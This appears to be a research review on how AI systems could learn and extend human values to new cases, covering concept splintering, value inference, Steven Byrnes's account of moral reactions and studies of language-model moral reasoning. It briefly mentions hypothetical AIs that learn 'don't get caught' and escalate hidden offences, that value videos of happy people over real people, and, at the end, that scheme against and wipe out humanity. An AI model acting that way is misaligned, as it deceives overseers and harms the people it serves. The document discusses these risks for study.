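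The two scores differ by 0.3 times the gap between happiness and freedom. That gap is small in ordinary lives, so they provide little evidence about which weights are right. If the labels are ratings with random errors of a constant size, the evidence from each rating grows with the square of the gap. One rating of the last life in the table, which has a gap of 2, then provides as much evidence as 400 ratings of lives with a gap of 0.1.

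*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a more general result for a family of statistical models. Observed conditions identify a concept only along the directions in which those conditions vary. Two models that agree on the observed conditions can still disagree on new ones unless a structural assumption links the new conditions to the old.

Language models seem to differ in how they weight values. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) cites two studies in which models' choices in dilemmas revealed priorities that were stable but varied from one model to another. If a system's weights are stable, someone who has measured them on diverging cases can predict its choices, just as the maze agents' scores predicted theirs. But knowing that a model shares people's concepts isn't enough to work out its weights.

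### When a concept splinters

Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other signs, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain, always came with it. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, imagine a police AI that learned this definition and now arrests heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Medical advances broke the correlation between these signs, and most people moved to a definition based on brain death. If doctors could one day rebuild brains, the definition would have to change again.

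Franklin and colleagues use the term *model splintering* for cases where conditions change so much that a concept stops being valid. The remedy, *concept extrapolation*, is to extend the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. They think every concept outside mathematics can splinter, because each refers to a collection of correlated features.

Death was once close to a natural latent by Wentworth and Lorell's definition, because each sign of death was nearly enough on its own to establish it. Transplant surgery removed that redundancy. A concept can therefore be natural when an evaluator learns it and stop being natural later.

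Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the ACE agent, discusses how concepts survive such changes in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. Some changes are trivial, since a car in a new colour is still a car. Others split a concept into more than one. The old idea of temperature, for example, split into the physicist's quantity and the feeling of warmth, which sometimes don't match.

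It may also be impossible to list in advance every way a concept could extend to new cases. Armstrong describes a classifier trained on pictures with one 0 above another, or one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit would also be enough to classify the pictures. The top and bottom digits are the useful candidates if new pictures put a 0 above a 1, but the left and right halves are the useful ones if new pictures combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another. How a concept should extend therefore depends partly on which features stop occurring together in new cases.

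Armstrong is hopeful about some cases that worry other researchers. An AI trained on videos of happy people might learn to value the videos themselves, because that goal fits the training data best. He believes that if the AI has a good model of the world, the next strongest candidate would be "there are real people, and they are happy", so developers could rule out the videos and keep this goal. He has not proved this, and says that no theory guarantees that extrapolation will succeed or that it will fail.

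Concepts can also splinter because the learner understands the world better. Byrnes argues that this would happen to "manipulation" in a very capable AI. A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* disagrees, arguing that any general intelligence has to divide problems into parts, and that the part working on one subgoal must not take over the parts working on others. The commenter concludes that it would need a concept of leaving another process's goals alone, which people and AIs might share. Byrnes replies that people don't hand subgoals to separate modules but keep the larger goal in mind while working on each part. The commenter admits that the argument doesn't establish what the shared concept would be.

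### Inferring one value from another

People care about far more outcomes than they act on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the task of predicting the values their behaviour hasn't revealed the *value generalisation problem*. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one, so no record of his behaviour shows this. Statistics can help where there are many similar cases, as when Spotify predicts whether someone will like an unfamiliar band. They help much less with personal circumstances, and not at all with events that have never happened. The problem also grows with an AI's abilities, because a more capable system can bring about more kinds of outcome.

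De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI should infer values from other values, as people do. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, because a scorpion threatens things that nearly everyone values, such as health. On this account, the value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic value, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other outcomes that the person cares about:

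$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of $o$ on an outcome $x$ is the expected value of $x$ happening or not happening if $o$ occurs, minus that expected value if $o$ does not occur.

Suppose someone values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts the risk from 10% to 4%. Vaccination raises the expected value from −10 to −4, so its impact is 6. If the sore arm counts for −1, vaccination is worth 5. For a person who is already immune, the impact is 0 and vaccination is worth −1. An AI that had recorded only "people like being vaccinated" would wrongly predict that the immune person would want the vaccine. It would also have no reason to expect the first person to avoid a friend with flu.

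De Font-Reaulx argues that this makes even unprecedented catastrophes easy to judge, since they would damage nearly everything people care about. That seems right. In the flourishing example, such a catastrophe would score −1 on all three features, so its overall score would be negative under any set of positive weights.

The happy but unfree life is a harder case. The formula can trace consequences back to happiness and freedom, but its result depends on the values of those two, which it takes as given. The method therefore reduces a very large number of unknown values to a smaller number of basic ones, whose weights must still be determined some other way. The result also depends on what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they falsely believe smoking is harmless.

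### Consulting one's own reactions

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suspects that people overestimate how well a concept such as "flourishing" extends to new cases. He argues that the word is largely a synonym for "good". Someone deciding whether a strange future counts as flourishing will imagine it from several angles, notice how each one feels, and probably say yes if the future seems good overall. The concept appears to work in every new case because the person's reactions produce the verdict each time. Byrnes says the same of "helpfulness" and "human values".

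An AI that had only learned the concept would have the concept's associations without the reactions. Suppose a helpful AI could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. Doing so would fit some connotations of helping and clash with others. A person would keep thinking about it and consulting their feelings. Byrnes doesn't know what the AI would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace its old concept with new ones that have no value attached, and become indifferent.

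If this is right, people may have no fixed set of weights for an AI to copy. They would work out how much freedom matters relative to happiness when a case forces them to. Weights estimated from ordinary cases would not capture that process.

The argument requires that merely thinking about something can feel good or bad. In *Social drives 1*, published in November 2025, Byrnes uses spiders to explain how this could work. The genome can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for one hidden nearby. If only the sight of a spider triggered the bad signal, closing one's eyes would bring relief, and the brain would learn that hidden spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that a Thought Assessor, one of his learned predictors of innate signals, responds to the idea of a nearby spider and triggers the real signal. On his account, people reason about morality in a similar way, by thinking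 various thoughts and noticing which ones appeal to them. He attributes that appeal largely to innate social drives such as sympathy.

### A button that harms distant aliens

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that such reactions can extend far beyond the experiences that trained them. A supernatural being offers someone a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a speck of dust in the eye of an alien so far away that no signal could ever pass between them, and in return 100,000 people will never contract HIV. The offer gets worse each day, and by the tenth, pressing the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in return for a small bubble tea for the person's spouse. Nobody would ever find out. Byrnes would press the button on the first day and refuse on the tenth.

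He contrasts this with an AI that has learned "don't get caught" and moves on from small offences to worse ones. The person with the button has also profited from a harm that nobody could detect, but doesn't go on to worse ones.

Part of Byrnes's explanation is that harming the aliens is unpleasant for the person, who imagines their suffering. The rest is *selective updating*, his suggestion that a person's compassion changes through learning only in the presence of other people. He hypothesizes that innate detectors for human faces, voices and touch switch this learning on. The aliens may have no faces and may communicate by gurgling, so they would not set off these detectors. The person can still feel for them, but doesn't learn from pressing the button that distant suffering is harmless.

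The same arrangement could preserve a mistaken reaction. In 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander described *trapped priors*, beliefs or fears that persist despite experiences that should correct them. If the idea of a spider triggers strong arousal, that arousal can itself serve as the training label, and nothing innate marks garden spiders as harmless. Byrnes thinks such a fear might survive thousands of encounters and require carefully designed exposure therapy to change. Selective updating would therefore protect whatever the model had already learned, including both compassion for strangers and fear of harmless animals.

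All of this is hypothesis. Byrnes called *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which gives his fuller account of the circuit, a sketch, and he describes the explanation of the aliens as oversimplified. The thought experiment is one person's prediction about his own behaviour. A commenter guesses that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and attributes much good behaviour to policing and to people's need for one another. Byrnes agrees. He uses human kindness to show that such a motivation is possible, and doesn't claim that everyone has it.

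Other researchers think empathy needs no special circuit. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that it arises naturally from learned reward models, so a learner would respond to others' emotions as if they were its own. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that someone else's pain and one's own are not very similar situations, and that brains easily attach different feelings to similar things, such as tofu and feta.

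### People who lack the usual reactions

People with strong psychopathic traits know what words like "cruel" mean but tend to have less empathy and remorse. If moral verdicts depend on consulting such feelings, these people's verdicts should be unusual, so comparing them with other people's verdicts is a partial test.

People with psychopathic traits mostly make standard moral judgements. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) cites a meta-analysis that found only a small relationship between psychopathic traits and non-standard moral judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) found that high levels of these traits affected people's choices but not their judgements. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015), however, found a difference in judgements when it separated causing emotional distress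 from causing physical harm. It argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without having the relevant feeling.

People born unable to feel pain provide a related case. According to *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (2017), such patients still showed activity in two brain regions that usually respond to other people's pain. They also used additional prefrontal regions, so they may have reached the response by reasoning about the other person's perspective.

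These findings count against the strongest version of Byrnes's argument, in which nobody could reach the usual verdict without the usual reaction. They are weaker evidence about AI, because even people with strong psychopathic traits have most other human drives and grew up hearing which acts others condemn. The standard dilemmas are also cases where learned principles should be enough to reach the usual verdict. And if people with these traits judge normally but choose differently, an AI's correct answers might be weak evidence of what it would do.

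### Models that already discuss strange cases

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* offers models like Claude Opus as a counterexample. These models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral situations, using intuitions from similar cases in their training text, people's discussions of morality, and later training on Anthropic's constitution. The commenter sees no reason why an AI could not keep consulting these intuitions, as people consult theirs.

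Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, give some support to this. They used 100 moral dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When three leading models wrote such lists, they captured 84–89% of the philosophers' content, but their ordinary answers to the dilemmas scored only 68–72% on the same points. For four much smaller models, the figures were 81–86% and 54–58%.

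So the small models could name almost as many relevant considerations as the large ones, but they fell further behind when they had to build an analysis from them. The models' list scores may be somewhat inflated, because another language model did the scoring and the models' lists tended to contain more distinct points than the philosophers' lists, which gave them more chances to match.

A model can also know the relevant considerations without reliably noticing and weighing them. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) found that several language models were significantly worse than people at spotting morally relevant features in scenarios that hid them among irrelevant details. Those models are now old, but Zhu and Lazar also cite a 2026 study in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear-cut cases.

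Good answers alone can't show whether a model is reasoning about a case or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues named this the *facsimile problem*, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). Byrnes similarly argues that a bizarre scenario may be quite familiar to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks truly new situations will still arise, just as today's world would be new to an ancient Egyptian.

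Byrnes accepts that current language models are "basically fine" and attributes this to their imitation of human writing. He expects the imitation to matter less as reinforcement learning takes up more of training, and thinks a future brain-like AI would not imitate people like this at all. He also told the commenter that he might have been thinking "kinda wrong" about the argument from one's own reactions and was still considering it.

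### Slavery and votes for women

The same commenter argues that culture and reasoning shaped much of modern morality, and that innate reactions alone would not have produced it. The commenter claims that almost nobody objected to slavery until the eighteenth century, although many people saw slaves suffer every day. That is too sweeping, partly because the enslaved had every reason to object. But slaveholders kept people enslaved even though they could see and hear them, which is hard to reconcile with an account based on innate compassion.

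In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that such failures occur because people can escape the discomfort of sympathy by looking away, by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, or by seeing that person as an enemy, as unimportant or as less than human. Sympathy can also go too far, as when someone worries about the feelings of a teddy bear. But if innate reactions are compatible with both owning slaves and freeing them, we can't predict from those reactions alone which a society will do.

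He replies to the commenter that culture can't push people in just any direction. Successful movements draw on something people already find motivating, such as compassion, justice, curiosity or spite, and nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves. People also absorb culture, especially from those they admire, because innate drives make them want to. He concedes that where people end up is complicated and "perhaps underdetermined".

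The two positions are easier to combine than they appear in the exchange. Innate drives could determine what people are able to care about, while culture and argument change how much each consideration counts. On Byrnes's account, compassion and hostility to outsiders both have innate roots. Abolition required compassion to outweigh that hostility. If so, an AI would need more than human-like reactions to extrapolate values as people do, since people with those reactions have reached opposite conclusions.

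Armstrong's favourite example of successful extrapolation also involves argument. The American Declaration of Independence stated that "all men are created equal". The men who wrote it did not have votes for women in mind, but Armstrong sees a fairly straight line through history and morality from that sentence to the suffragettes. But the people who call this a success hold the values that the change produced. The commenter notes that an ancient Egyptian would probably think badly of today's morality. We might expect the Egyptian to agree with us after enough reflection, but we would expect that whether or not it was true.

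### Technologies that change the categories

An AI that acts on the world can also change which abstractions are natural. Byrnes thinks some advocates of natural abstractions overlook this. Deciding whether a new technology is good requires evaluating a world in which people use it, and that world may not divide into the same categories as the present one. He raised the point with Wentworth in 2022, but they talked past each other.

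At present, one person has one body, one set of memories and one vote, so an evaluator could attach value to "a person" without its training ever separating these. If a new technology made it easy to copy minds, they would no longer always go together. An AI deciding whether to develop that technology would have to judge the resulting future in advance, using a concept formed before the question arose. Even if the AI agreed perfectly with people about who counts as a person today, that agreement would not determine its judgment.

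### What each side expects

The disagreements lead to different predictions about an AI with accurate concepts and a good understanding of the world.

| Position | Where the AI should agree with people | Where it should go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Values can be inferred from other values | New outcomes that help or harm most of what people care about | Conflicts between basic values, and cases where people act on false beliefs |
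| Extrapolation requires consulting human-like reactions | Cases similar to those people have already written about | Truly new cases, even some that people find easy |
| Culture and argument can do most of the work | New cases that existing human arguments can reach | Questions on which thoughtful people also disagree |

It is also disputed whether people would come to agree with each other. If shared innate reactions guide moral thinking, people's views should move closer together after enough reflection. Another commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* is about 70% confident that most people would end up quite close. But this commenter also guesses that, after one day's thought, Byrnes's moral judgements would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's.

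Some researchers expect an AI that extrapolates values wrongly to scheme against people and wipe them out, while others expect it to drift off course gradually or to produce a future that is good but worse than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards expecting blatant failures, but calls that view "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".
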